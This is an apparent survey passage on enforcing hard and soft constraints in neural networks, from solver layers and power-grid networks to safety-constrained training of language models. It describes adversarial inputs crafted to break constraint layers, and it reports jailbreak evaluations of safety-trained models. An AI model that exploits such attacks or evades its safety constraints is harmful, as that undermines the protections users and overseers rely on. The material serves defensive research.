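The attack produced undefined values for 98% of inputs in the 50 × 50 task and for all inputs in the other three settings. In the car task, the attacker could change only the picture. The altered pictures didn't have to resemble the originals, although some did. Wong and colleagues also targeted the singular matrix nearest to the original, which should have been easier to reach, but this worked for at most 7% of inputs because rounding errors usually left the target matrix not quite singular.

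One defence limits the condition number of a matrix to at most B. Before the solver runs, the defence computes the singular values and sets a minimum equal to the largest one divided by B, raising any smaller values to that minimum. None of the attacks succeeded with B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200.

However, the solver now works on different equations. With B = 100, the output for the two equations above changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.57, 0.43) and misses each equation by about 0.001, even though a solver can easily handle the original condition number of 402. Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error in the solution is at most the original condition number divided by B, but this bound is infinite for a singular matrix. The defence therefore produces an output where there would have been none, but that output may be wrong and may break the original rule.

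The table shows how training with the defence affected results on ordinary inputs.

| Task | No defence | B = 2 | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Sudoku, correct cells | 91% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Speed planning, average loss | 7,929 | 6.6 | 83 | 118 | 1,382 |

The Sudoku results had a standard deviation of 9 to 20 percentage points across training runs, so the improvement could be chance. In speed planning, the standard deviation without the defence was 38,565, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the average. The defence seems to have made such runs rarer or less severe.

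In the 50 × 50 task, the defence raised the test loss at every limit except 200. The task is a poor test of accuracy, though, because Wong and colleagues assigned each input to one of 50 bins at random, so nothing the networks learned could help on new inputs. Giving every bin the same probability would result in a test loss of 3.91, and their best network had a loss of 3.93.

The attack works only if the input can change the matrix. Wong and colleagues point out that it can't work on the ordinary Sudoku layer of Amos and Kolter, because the matrix is the same for every puzzle. The attack also can't work on Πnet in DC3's benchmark, where A and C are fixed. HardNet lacks this protection when A depends on the input, because its formula contains the pseudoinverse of A, which grows without limit as A approaches a singular matrix.

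Even with a fixed matrix, an attacker can make the constraints impossible to satisfy if the network reads each user's minimum share from the input. For example, if two users share a capacity of 1, the attacker can raise both minimums to 0.6. In an appendix, Wong and colleagues describe a gradient search for contradictory inequalities. It succeeded on an example with two inequalities but was slow and unstable on larger ones.

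### What solvers do when there is no solution

An undefined value is easy to detect, but Wong and colleagues also found cases in which the software returned an ordinary-looking wrong answer. When the inequalities contradicted each other, OptNet's solver, qpth, returned an output that violated them and gave no warning, whereas CVXPY reported that the same problem had no solution. A linear solver in PyTorch returned wildly incorrect results for singular matrices. A program can catch such errors by checking the output against the constraints, but it then needs a fallback. Wong and colleagues doubt that a car can have a single default action that is always safe, because the safest response depends on the surrounding traffic.

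Some software now handles these cases better. According to PyTorch's documentation, its current function for solving linear equations raises an error if a matrix isn't invertible. One such matrix in a batch triggers the error, so a malicious input could block the answers for the other inputs in the batch. The check doesn't rule out huge or inaccurate answers, because a nearly singular matrix is still invertible.

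Many layers still assume that a solution exists, including the one in *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024). Others relax the rules when they conflict. *Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning* (Bambade, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPLayer, which makes the problem feasible by shifting the limits as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared shifts. If two shares must each be at least 0.6 and their total can be at most 1, QPLayer would return (0.533, 0.533), which breaks all three rules by 0.067. The layer also outputs the shift, which is zero exactly when the original problem is feasible, so the surrounding program can check whether the output obeys the rules.

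Bambade and colleagues designed QPLayer mainly for training, when constraints that the network is still learning may temporarily conflict. After deployment, an attacker could exploit the same flexibility by creating a conflict that makes the layer relax an important constraint. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives a way to limit this damage by keeping the most important constraints and minimizing the violation of the rest. If the capacity constraint takes priority, the output becomes (0.5, 0.5), and each user gets 0.1 less than the minimum.

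When the rules don't conflict, a relaxed layer should still enforce them exactly. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2024) describes a solver that turns the hard constraints into penalties, so that a solution always exists. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) proves that its relaxed problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original is feasible and the penalty weight is large enough. As with the exact penalty in training, the weight required depends on the problem, which here changes with the input.

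Even solvers made for conflicting rules can fail. In *Elastic ODYN*, Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026) tested three such solvers on five small contradictory problems, such as finding two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to at least 2.5. At a tolerance of one billionth, their own solver found the closest compromise in all five, the commercial solver Gurobi in two, and ProxQP, on which QPLayer is built, in none. On a standard collection of difficult problems, their solver failed in 3.9% of cases at medium accuracy and 15.5% at high accuracy. They did not test inputs that an attacker had optimized to make their solver fail, and it could fail more often on those.

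### The worst case for a network trained with penalties

A network trained with a penalty has no constraint layer to attack, but an attacker can search for inputs that make the network violate the constraint. Gradient search finds some of these inputs but may miss the one that causes the largest violation. For small networks, a program can compute the largest violation exactly.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, searched for the largest constraint violation in networks trained without penalties. These networks choose the output of each generator in a power grid from the demand at each location. For each ReLU, a variable that is either 0 or 1 records whether it passes its input on or returns zero. Once these variables are set, the rest of the network is linear, so finding the demand that causes the largest violation is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear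 optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no demand in the permitted range causes a larger violation.

In one study of power grids, each demand could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. In a grid with 118 nodes, the largest violation of a generator limit in 100,000 sampled cases was 149 megawatts, but the true worst case was 998 megawatts, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. Across all the grids and both kinds of limit checked, the worst case was on average 6.7 times the largest violation in the samples, and in one case 32.7 times.

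The worst inputs lay at the edge of the range, so it helps to train the network on a wider range than it will be used on. In three grids, narrowing the range to between 68% and 92% after training reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original value.

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) applied the method to networks trained with penalties for violating the generator limits. The table gives their results in megawatts for the 118-node grid.

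| Penalty on the violation | Average violation on test data | Worst possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 572 |
| Absolute value | 1.57 | 246 |
| Square | 0.58 | 209 |
| Exponential | 3.23 | 177 |

The squared penalty reduced the worst-case violation by 63%, but it was still about 360 times the average violation. The average is also a poor guide to which network is safest, since the exponential penalty had the highest average and the lowest worst case. These figures are somewhat biased towards penalties, because Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the penalty weights that gave the smallest worst-case violation.

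Their networks had only 20 units per layer. The exact method becomes too slow for large networks and for the nonlinear equations of alternating current. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) therefore compute a proven upper bound on the violation. Their program encloses each nonlinear step between two linear functions and carries these functions through the network. A fast version can run during training, where they add the upper bound to the loss as a penalty. After training, a slower version tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases.

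One of their networks for a 118-node grid, trained with ordinary penalties, broke no generator limit in 5,000 test cases, but the proven upper bound on its violations was 6.06 times a reference power. Penalizing this bound in training lowered it to 1.14 times the reference power without raising the cost of the solutions. On the other three grids, the bound for this type of network fell by 45% to 89%.

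Training may lower the ceiling only by making the network easier to analyse, without lowering the true worst case. For example, in a second type of network, which predicts the voltages throughout the grid, penalizing the ceiling lowered it from 70.98 to 2.32 for the 118-node grid, while the largest violation found in the test cases rose from 1.21 to 1.48. The true worst case of the new network lies between 1.48 and 2.32, but that of the old one could be anywhere between 1.21 and 70.98.

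In some cases, the proven upper limit on violations was zero. For a 57-node grid, Giraud and colleagues showed that a network trained with soft penalties never overloads a power line for any demand within the permitted range. Soft training followed by a proof can therefore give the same assurance as a hard constraint, but only for the weights and input range that the proof covers. A retrained network needs a new proof, and the assurance doesn't hold if an attacker can report a demand outside the range.

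## What happens when the constraint itself is wrong

A proof that a network never overloads a power line relies on the line's rating in the program. If someone entered the wrong rating, the proof still goes through and the line can still overheat. There are four kinds of error to distinguish:

- The rule is too strict. The program limits the two users' total to 1, but the true capacity is 1.2.
- The rule is too loose. The program has a limit of 1, but the true capacity is 0.8.
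- The rules contradict each other, so the feasible set is empty. Each user must get at least 0.6 of a capacity of 1.
- The rule has the right form, but a wrong model or measurement supplies its numbers. For example, a faulty meter reports the capacity.

A policy that someone translates badly into code for an AI agent can fail in the same ways.

### Limits that are too strict or too loose

If the true limit on the sum of the two outputs is 1.2, the best correction of the raw output (0.9, 0.6) is (0.75, 0.45). A projection layer with a limit of 1 returns (0.65, 0.35) instead. More data doesn't help, because even if every training example gives (0.75, 0.45) as the right answer, the closest output the layer can produce is still (0.65, 0.35).

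A quadratic penalty with the same wrong limit and a weight of 0.75 gives a total of 1.2, which is exactly right, but only by luck. When the objective alone would give a total D above the written limit L, the penalty gives a weighted average of the two:

total = (D + 2ρL) / (1 + 2ρ)

For example, a network may be given an upper limit of L = 1.0 when the data alone would lead it to output D = 1.5. A hard constraint layer holds the output to 1.0. A soft penalty with weight ρ = 0.75 gives 40% of D plus 60% of L, which is 1.2. If the true limit is 1.2, the penalty's result is exactly right, because D is 0.3 too high, L is 0.2 too low, and the weighted errors cancel. If the true limit is 0.8, D and L are both too high, so their errors can't cancel. The layer then exceeds the true limit by 0.2 and the penalty exceeds it by 0.4.

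In training, D comes from the data. If the data are right and the rule is too strict, a penalty produces a smaller error than a layer. With D = 1.2, for example, the penalty gives a total of 1.08, while the layer gives 1. If the rule is right and the data are wrong, the layer does better. If both are wrong, the penalty reliably does better than the layer only when the data are closer to the truth than the rule is. Otherwise, it can help only if the two errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, as they did above.

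Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, studied the case where the constraint is correct but the data are inaccurate. They trained networks on numerical solutions of varying accuracy, with the correct equation as a penalty. The penalty corrected part of the error in the data, but accuracy stopped improving at a level set by the data. A hard constraint could have forced the networks to satisfy the equation even where the data violated it.

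*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example in which the rule contradicts the data. The network had to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2, but the rule required y ≤ x. The mean squared error on new data was 0.028 without the rule, 0.96 with a penalty and 0.99 with a hard layer. The penalty's error was almost as large as the hard layer's because the penalty was strong. The amount by which the network still broke the rule implies a penalty weight of about 100. A weight of 1 would have cut the error to about a quarter of the hard layer's.

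Engineers can catch some overly strict rules by checking them against the training data first. In another test by Iftakher and colleagues, an unconstrained network reproduced data from a simulated distillation column almost perfectly, with an error of 0.00000004, but violated six balance equations by 0.24 on average, so the data must violate them too. Enforcing all six equations raised the error to 0.11 with a constraint layer and 0.087 with a penalty. In a separate run that used only the four equations the data satisfied, the network with the layer had an error about a quarter lower than the unconstrained network's.

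By elimination, the conflict lies in the other two equations, which balance each refrigerant separately. Iftakher and colleagues suggest that raw data may not obey the known physics, but a mistake in the two equations would produce the same conflict. This check can't detect a rule that is too loose, because good examples satisfy it anyway.

### Rules that contradict each other

When each user must get at least 0.6 of a capacity of 1, a good solver reports that the problem has no solution. (Not every solver does, as Wong and colleagues found.)

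With Lagrange multipliers, the sign of trouble is growth without limit. The amounts by which an output exceeds or falls short of the three limits always have the same sum:

(y₁ + y₂ − 1) + (0.6 − y₁) + (0.6 − y₂) = 0.2

Every update therefore raises the sum of the three multipliers by at least 0.2 times the dual step size. The output can still look normal. If each update follows a full minimization and the step size is 0.5, the output settles at (0.533, 0.533), the same compromise QPLayer would return, while the multipliers keep growing.

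Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for this growth as a diagnostic, though it isn't proof. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a multiplier can also become very large when an agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a rule. Large multipliers cause large updates that destabilize training, so they rescale the multipliers and the weight on the main task to add up to 1. This prevents runaway growth, but an impossible rule can then take almost all the weight and leave the agent hardly any incentive to do its task.

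Separate multipliers can also show where the conflict lies. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state of a system its own multiplier and proves that the multiplier tends to infinity in states where the safety rule can't be satisfied. In other states, the multiplier is zero if the rule is satisfied with a margin and finite if it is only just satisfied.

A fixed penalty gives no such warning. Training settles with some violation remaining, but a quadratic penalty also leaves some violation when the rules are compatible. An engineer would have to raise the penalty weight to tell the two cases apart. The violation then shrinks towards zero if the rules are compatible, but with the contradictory rules at least one violation stays at 0.067 or more at any weight.

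### Slack variables

The usual compromise is a slack variable, a term that has two different meanings. In textbooks, a slack variable s ≥ 0 turns the inequality g ≤ 0 into the equation g + s = 0. It measures the room to spare and relaxes nothing, and Iftakher and colleagues use it in this sense. In a layer that must always return an answer, the slack ξ is instead a violation that the layer may buy at a price:

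minimize ‖y − r‖² + λξ² subject to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + ξ and ξ ≥ 0

At the minimum, ξ equals the violation, so this is the same quadratic penalty with weight λ, except that it also applies when the network is in use. With λ = 0.75, the total is again 1.2. A linear penalty of λξ works like the exact penalty instead, so it leaves no violation if the rule can be satisfied and λ is large enough.

The layer now guarantees only that the rule is violated by at most ξ. As with QPLayer's shift, the surrounding program can check ξ and take no action when ξ is too large. An engineer can also cap ξ, which gives a hard constraint with a looser limit, but then the problem can again have no solution.

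### Networks trained with the wrong equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) computes a quantity such as the velocity of a fluid at each point. Its training loss includes the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy an equation of physics. If the equation contains a wrong number, a low residual means that the output nearly satisfies the wrong equation.

In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) deliberately gave networks equations with wrong coefficients. One test used the flow in a square box with a sliding lid. At the faster of the two flow settings, errors of 5% to 100% in the coefficient changed the solution by 26% to 71%, but the training losses were 0.0071 to 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct equation. Some of the difference in the solutions may be ordinary variation, since even networks with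 the correct coefficient differed from reference data by 10% to 63%.

The loss can be lower for the wrong equation than for the right one, because a smaller viscosity shrinks one of the terms in the residual. In one comparison, the loss after 25,000 training steps was 0.0063 with the wrong coefficient and 0.0075 with the right one. After further training with a second algorithm, it was 0.00058 with the wrong coefficient and 0.00025 with the right one.

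McShannon and Dietrich also give a way to recover the coefficient from a finished network. They write the residual as A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, B contains the terms it multiplies and A contains the rest. They then compute the value that makes the residual smallest for the frozen network:

ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB

On Burgers' equation, a standard model of a fluid in one dimension, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks. It also flagged every network whose coefficient was off by 2% or more, and 9 of 12 whose coefficient was off by 1%. The test compares the recovered coefficient with the documented one, so it can catch a typing error but not a documented value that is itself wrong.

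A mistake in the equation is harder to find when it is also built into the network. Another equation has smooth solutions only for isolated values of a certain rate, which appeared in both the equation and the network's architecture. When only the equation had the wrong rate, it conflicted with the architecture, and a 0.2% error raised the residual above that of every correct network. When both had the same wrong rate, the residual stayed in the normal range for errors of up to 2%. McShannon and Dietrich didn't test whether more precise training would reveal these errors.

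*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (Ma, Boullé and colleagues, 2026) tested equations with wrong or missing terms. Its networks learned to predict how a fluid obeying Burgers' equation moves from a given starting state. The table gives the relative error of the predictions, with and without a correction that a second network learned.

| Equation in the training loss | Error | Error with learned correction |
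|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.79% | – |
| None, data only | 2.07% | – |
| Extra cubic term | 14.23% | 0.99% |
| Transport term missing | 7.98% | 1.01% |
| Viscosity term missing | 6.64% | 0.95% |

Compared with training on data alone, the correct equation more than halved the error, while the wrong ones made it three to seven times as large. In a second problem, about a chemical that diffuses and reacts, a wrong equation gave an error of 161%, compared with 0.36% for data alone. The wrong equations raised the error this much even though the data in both problems were exact and plentiful. With a soft penalty, the network can fit the data despite a wrong rule only if the penalty's weight is low enough.

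The second network in the table learns a correction and adds it to the incorrect equation. A flexible enough correction could cancel the whole equation and leave only the data to determine the solution. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) warns that such corrections need enough prior information about their scale to be well determined. In the Burgers tests, the predictions were only about 1% off, but the learned correction differed from the true one by 19% to 25%. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the learned correction is right.

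A network's uncertainty estimate may not reveal that the constraint is wrong. In *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026), a wrong physical model made both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates unreliable. A learned correction restored most of the accuracy.

If the form of the equation is right and only a coefficient is uncertain, training can estimate the coefficient while a projection layer enforces the equation. *DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) does this for differential equations. The layer enforces the equation with whatever coefficient training has found, much as Amos and Kolter's Sudoku layer enforced the rules it had learned.

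### Safety filters with the wrong model

Safety filters often need a model of the machine to predict an action's effects. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, built a filter for a simulated four-legged robot. A network, the safety critic, scores how likely the robot is to avoid a failure, such as a fall, over the next few steps. The filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible to keep the score from dropping too fast. In one version, a simulator predicts the next state, and the filter uses the score's gradient with respect to the action to choose the direction of the correction.

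If the simulator is wrong, they warn, the filter may correct actions "in an inconsistent direction". Suppose the simulator predicts that each extra unit of braking raises the safety score by 1. The filter adds half a unit to raise the score by 0.5. On ice, that extra braking might make the robot slip and lower the score by 0.5 instead. The filter would then have made the robot less safe, even though its constraint was satisfied exactly according to the simulator.

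In one recorded run on uneven ground with strong pushes, the simulator predicted that the score would fall to about 0.5, but the actual score of the state the robot reached stayed close to 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections. An overestimate would make the filter miss a real danger. A second version of the filter learns the effect of each action from recorded movements instead of using the simulator. It did better under pushes and on unfamiliar ground, while the simulator version did better when random noise often disturbed the actions.

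Both versions use a slack variable that gets cheaper as the critic becomes less certain. Let a be the list of slopes, v the amount by which the proposed action u₀ misses the constraint, and σ the disagreement among five critics. The filter outputs

u = u₀ + v · a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Ju and colleagues set λ to 1,000. With a slope of 1 and a σ of 0.3, the slack then leaves less than 0.01% of v uncorrected. With a slope of 0.01, it leaves almost half, which prevents an enormous correction when the action barely affects the score. However, critics tend to disagree most in unfamiliar situations, so the rule can be loosest where the robot is least prepared. To offset this, they base the score on the more pessimistic critics.

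### Learned constraints

The critic is itself a learned constraint, so even a filter that enforced it exactly would inherit its errors. Ju and colleagues trained it on flat ground and tested it under strong pushes. It classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. In such cases, the filter may do nothing. It also classified 6% to 7% of safe episodes as unsafe. (The reported accuracy of about 60% is lower than these error rates allow, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

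A safety margin, like the one for the distance tracker, reduces the number of missed dangers but makes the rule stricter. Suppose an engineer estimates the shared capacity as 1, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A limit of 1 is then too high half the time. A limit of 0.8 is too high only about 2% of the time, but it gives up a fifth of the estimated capacity. The layer enforces either limit exactly, but it keeps the output within the real capacity only with some probability. The same is true of the harm classifier that Dai and colleagues used, and of safety boundaries learned inside a language model.

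## Experiments on constraining language models through training and hidden states

The harm classifier of Dai and colleagues is part of Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that later work on constrained training of language models often builds on. Safe RLHF modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then trains to write high-scoring answers. To keep it from producing odd text that happens to score well, training also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model.

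With a single score, crowdworkers have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues asked for two separate judgements and trained two networks, a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The training problem was then to

maximize the average of r(x, y) subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ d

with one Lagrange multiplier for the limit d. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators judged the answers of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, both more helpful and less harmful.

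The constraint can hold even when some answers are harmful, because harmless answers can have negative costs that offset the positive ones. Suppose the limit d is 0, 95% of answers have a cost of −0.1, and 5% have a cost of +1.5. The average is −0.095 + 0.075 = −0.02, so the constraint holds although one answer in twenty is harmful. If negative costs counted as zero, the average would be 0.075 and the constraint would fail. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the same training method, reports that the whole distribution of costs shifted toward lower values. Such a shift lowers the average, but some answers can still have high costs.

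*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds such a guarantee. In the example, however, the average is below the limit, so more confidence in the average doesn't help. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. For every cost level, the share of answers above that level should be no larger than the reference model's. This covers the tail, but if 5% of the reference model's answers are harmful, 5% of the new model's may be too.

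### A multiplier for every prompt

In July 2026, Hounie and colleagues tested whether giving each training sample its own multiplier reduces constraint loss on the worst samples. They started with a 7-billion-weight Llama model that was helpful but unsafe. Training had to keep the model close to its starting point on ordinary requests, as measured by KL divergence, while satisfying two pointwise constraints: the probability of refusal had to be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every ordinary prompt. They compared per-sample multipliers, which they trained with the augmented Lagrangian, with an average constraint and a fixed penalty. The table gives the mean constraint loss over the worst 5% of test samples and the divergence from the starting model, where lower is better for both.

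| Method | Worst 5% of samples | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Average constraint | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Pointwise constraints | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In a second task, ranking search results, tightening the average constraint or increasing the penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged. The worst 5% averaged 120 with an average constraint, 105 with a penalty and 2.4 with pointwise constraints.

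The pointwise model refused all the held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 5%. The win rate fell by 9% for models trained with average constraints or rival methods at the same refusal rate. On another set of prompts, a cost model classified 96% of the pointwise model's answers as harmless, compared with 71% for the model trained with a fixed penalty and 53% and 78% for models trained with two average limits.

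Some individual constraints may not be worth satisfying, so Hounie and colleagues also tried a version with a slack variable for each sample. A low penalty on slack reduced the divergence from 0.2 to 0.087, but the share of harmless answers fell from 96% to 60%.

These are good results for a soft method, but they don't guarantee that the constraints will hold on a new prompt. Hounie and colleagues give no bound on how well the constraints generalize beyond the training samples. The constraints also concern the probability of a refusal, so they don't measure how harmful the model's output is when it doesn't refuse.

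### A limit on the share of failures

In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab proposed limiting how many safety prompts a model may get worse on during fine-tuning. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they measure the degradation Δ, which is the increase in the model's loss on a known safe answer. At most 5% of the prompts may have a Δ above 0.1.

Gradient descent can't work with a count of failures, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. They therefore replace each prompt's contribution to the count, which is 0 or 1, with a ramp that is never smaller:

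max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1))

With these numbers, the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(0, Δ), so training requires the average of max(0, Δ) to be at most 0.005. This still limits an average, but it is a much better limit than the one in Safe RLHF because prompts that improve cannot offset those that degrade. If more than 5% of the prompts degraded by over 0.1, they alone would push the average above 0.005.

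At each training step, a filter makes the smallest change to the fine-tuning gradient that keeps the constraint satisfied after the step, according to a linear approximation. A barrier filter uses the same formula to find the closest permitted action. The training filter corrects weight updates instead, so it stops acting when training ends. Each step estimates the constraint from a small random batch, so some violation is possible even on the safety dataset.

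Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 safe examples, a step they call alignment. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful. The table gives results for when the other half were school mathematics problems. It lists the percentage of 700 new harmful prompts for which a classifier flagged the answer, and the percentage of mathematics problems the models solved.

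| Model | Flagged: aligned | Flagged: ordinary fine-tuning | Flagged: chance constraint | Solved: aligned | Solved: ordinary fine-tuning | Solved: chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The constraint preserved the safety of the aligned model, as intended, but that model wasn't very safe, and a limit on degradation couldn't fix that. The alignment step had even raised the share of flagged answers, from 43% to 55% for the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for Llama.

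The chance constraint also lowered accuracy in mathematics, where the smaller Qwen model solved 27% of the problems instead of 63%. A rival method, SafeGrad, reached 54%, but 50% of its answers were flagged. On easier classification tasks, the constraint lowered accuracy by at most a few points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint also roughly doubles the time per training step.

### A fixed penalty against a multiplier

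Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went the other way and removed the multiplier from Safe RLHF. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

where λ is now a fixed weight. This is the exact penalty, applied to the average cost. They argue that guarantees for multiplier methods cover only an average over the training iterations, and that averaging the weights of a large model isn't feasible. With a fixed weight there is a single solution. They prove that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. (The argument works as stated if rewards can't be negative. If they can be as low as −R, the violation can reach 2ε.)

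With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a weight of 100. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate weight by trial and error, without using R. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global optimum, which nobody can check for a language model.

They also say that engineers have to tune the multiplier prompt by prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is unnecessary for an average constraint. If a model could produce any distribution over answers, the Safe RLHF problem with its KL penalty would be convex, and one multiplier would solve it exactly. The average cost never rises as the multiplier grows, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the value at which the cost meets the limit. The method then samples several answers to each prompt from the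 unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

Real training adjusts weights and can't choose any distribution it likes, so the multiplier may still oscillate, and Pandit and colleagues have a point there. Either damping or a large enough exact penalty can help, so the choice is mostly about which is easier to tune. The experiments by Hounie and colleagues fit this view. Their fixed penalty and average constraint had the same tail in the safety test, although the penalty moved the model five times as far from its starting point. (Their penalty was apparently a weighted sum, so the result may not apply to an exact penalty.)

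With either choice, the model can still meet the average constraint while giving some harmful answers. In the example where one answer in twenty is harmful, the average cost is −0.02, so Pandit and colleagues' penalty is zero. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and they reject a constraint on each answer because they expect it to make training brittle.

The experiments by Pandit and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they also replaced the cost model. They trained theirs on 2,500 answers, using only labels of harmful or harmless. Safe RLHF's cost model also learns from comparisons between answers, so it has to score one of two harmless answers as worse than the other. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the comparisons can push a harmless answer's score over the limit.

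People compared the two systems' answers to 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred CS-RLHF in 602 cases and Safe RLHF in 503. On 120 jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts written to get around safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, these answers were scored with CS-RLHF's own cost model, which CS-RLHF had been trained to satisfy. The human comparison is better evidence, and it shows a modest gain from the two changes together.

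Another result suggests that the old cost model did not work properly in these tests. It accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, while human experts confirmed at least 714 of them as safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the cost model's sensitivity to keywords, but a misplaced threshold could explain it equally well.

### TROLL puts a projection into training

Researchers have also used constraint layers in language-model training, though for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a batch of answers, and several gradient steps then make the better ones more likely. If the model moves too far from the version that generated the answers, the batch is no longer reliable for further updates and training can collapse. The usual protection is clipping, which ignores the gradient that would push a token's probability further once it has changed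 by more than a set ratio.

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. Let p be the old model's distribution over the next token and q the new model's. For every token in the batch, TROLL finds the distribution π that is closest to q, measured by KL(π‖q), among those with KL(π‖p) ≤ ε. The solution is a blend of the two:

π ∝ p^(η/(η+1)) · q^(1/(η+1))

The number η is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. It is zero if q already satisfies the limit, and otherwise it takes the value at which KL(π‖p) equals ε. Finding it means maximizing the dual function

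D(η) = −ηε − (η + 1) · log Σ p^(η/(η+1)) · q^(1/(η+1))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. However large the vocabulary, this is a search over a single number, and a few rounds of narrowing an interval are enough.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) in the old model and (0.3, 0.7) in the new one. The divergence is 0.58. With ε = 0.05, η is about 2.2 and the projection gives (0.665, 0.335).

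Becker and colleagues compute the backward pass by applying OptNet's implicit differentiation to the search for η, which gives a formula for how η changes with the new model's output. When the limit is binding, clipping blocks the gradient, whereas the projection removes only one direction from it, as any projection onto a boundary does. With two tokens that is the only direction, so no gradient gets through, but with more tokens the model can still learn how to divide the permitted change among them.

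The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so storing a full distribution for every position would take too much memory. But nearly all the probability usually lies on a few tokens. TROLL keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99.999% of the probability, up to a maximum of 64, and always includes the token the model chose. This leaves 5 to 10 tokens on average, and the rest get a tiny default probability. Becker and colleagues prove that if both models have the same top tokens with the same total probability, limiting the divergence between the shortened distributions to 0.05 keeps the divergence between the full distributions below 0.051.

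The TROLL experiments used models with up to 14 billion weights, trained on mathematics and programming problems. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved 69.1% of held-out mathematics problems using TROLL's projection, compared with 64.0% using clipping. Across algorithms, the gain was usually 3 to 10 percentage points, and on programming problems it was 7 to 18. With one algorithm, GSPO, the score collapsed to zero with clipping but reached 70.6% with the projection. A few comparisons showed no gain. For example, Dr.GRPO scored 54.6% with the projection and 54.9% with clipping on a broader set of mathematics tests. The two methods restrained about the same number of tokens, so the improvement comes from how TROLL restrains them.

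TROLL applies its limit to π, the distribution that enters the loss, but the network itself still outputs q, which can be any distance from p. To pull q towards π, Becker and colleagues add a soft penalty on the divergence between them. The unprojected network also generates the next batch of training answers. The finished model runs without the projection, so it is not constrained. The limit also does not concern harmful content. TROLL is evidence that a differentiable projection can run at the scale of a language model and make training more stable.

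### A learned safe region inside the model

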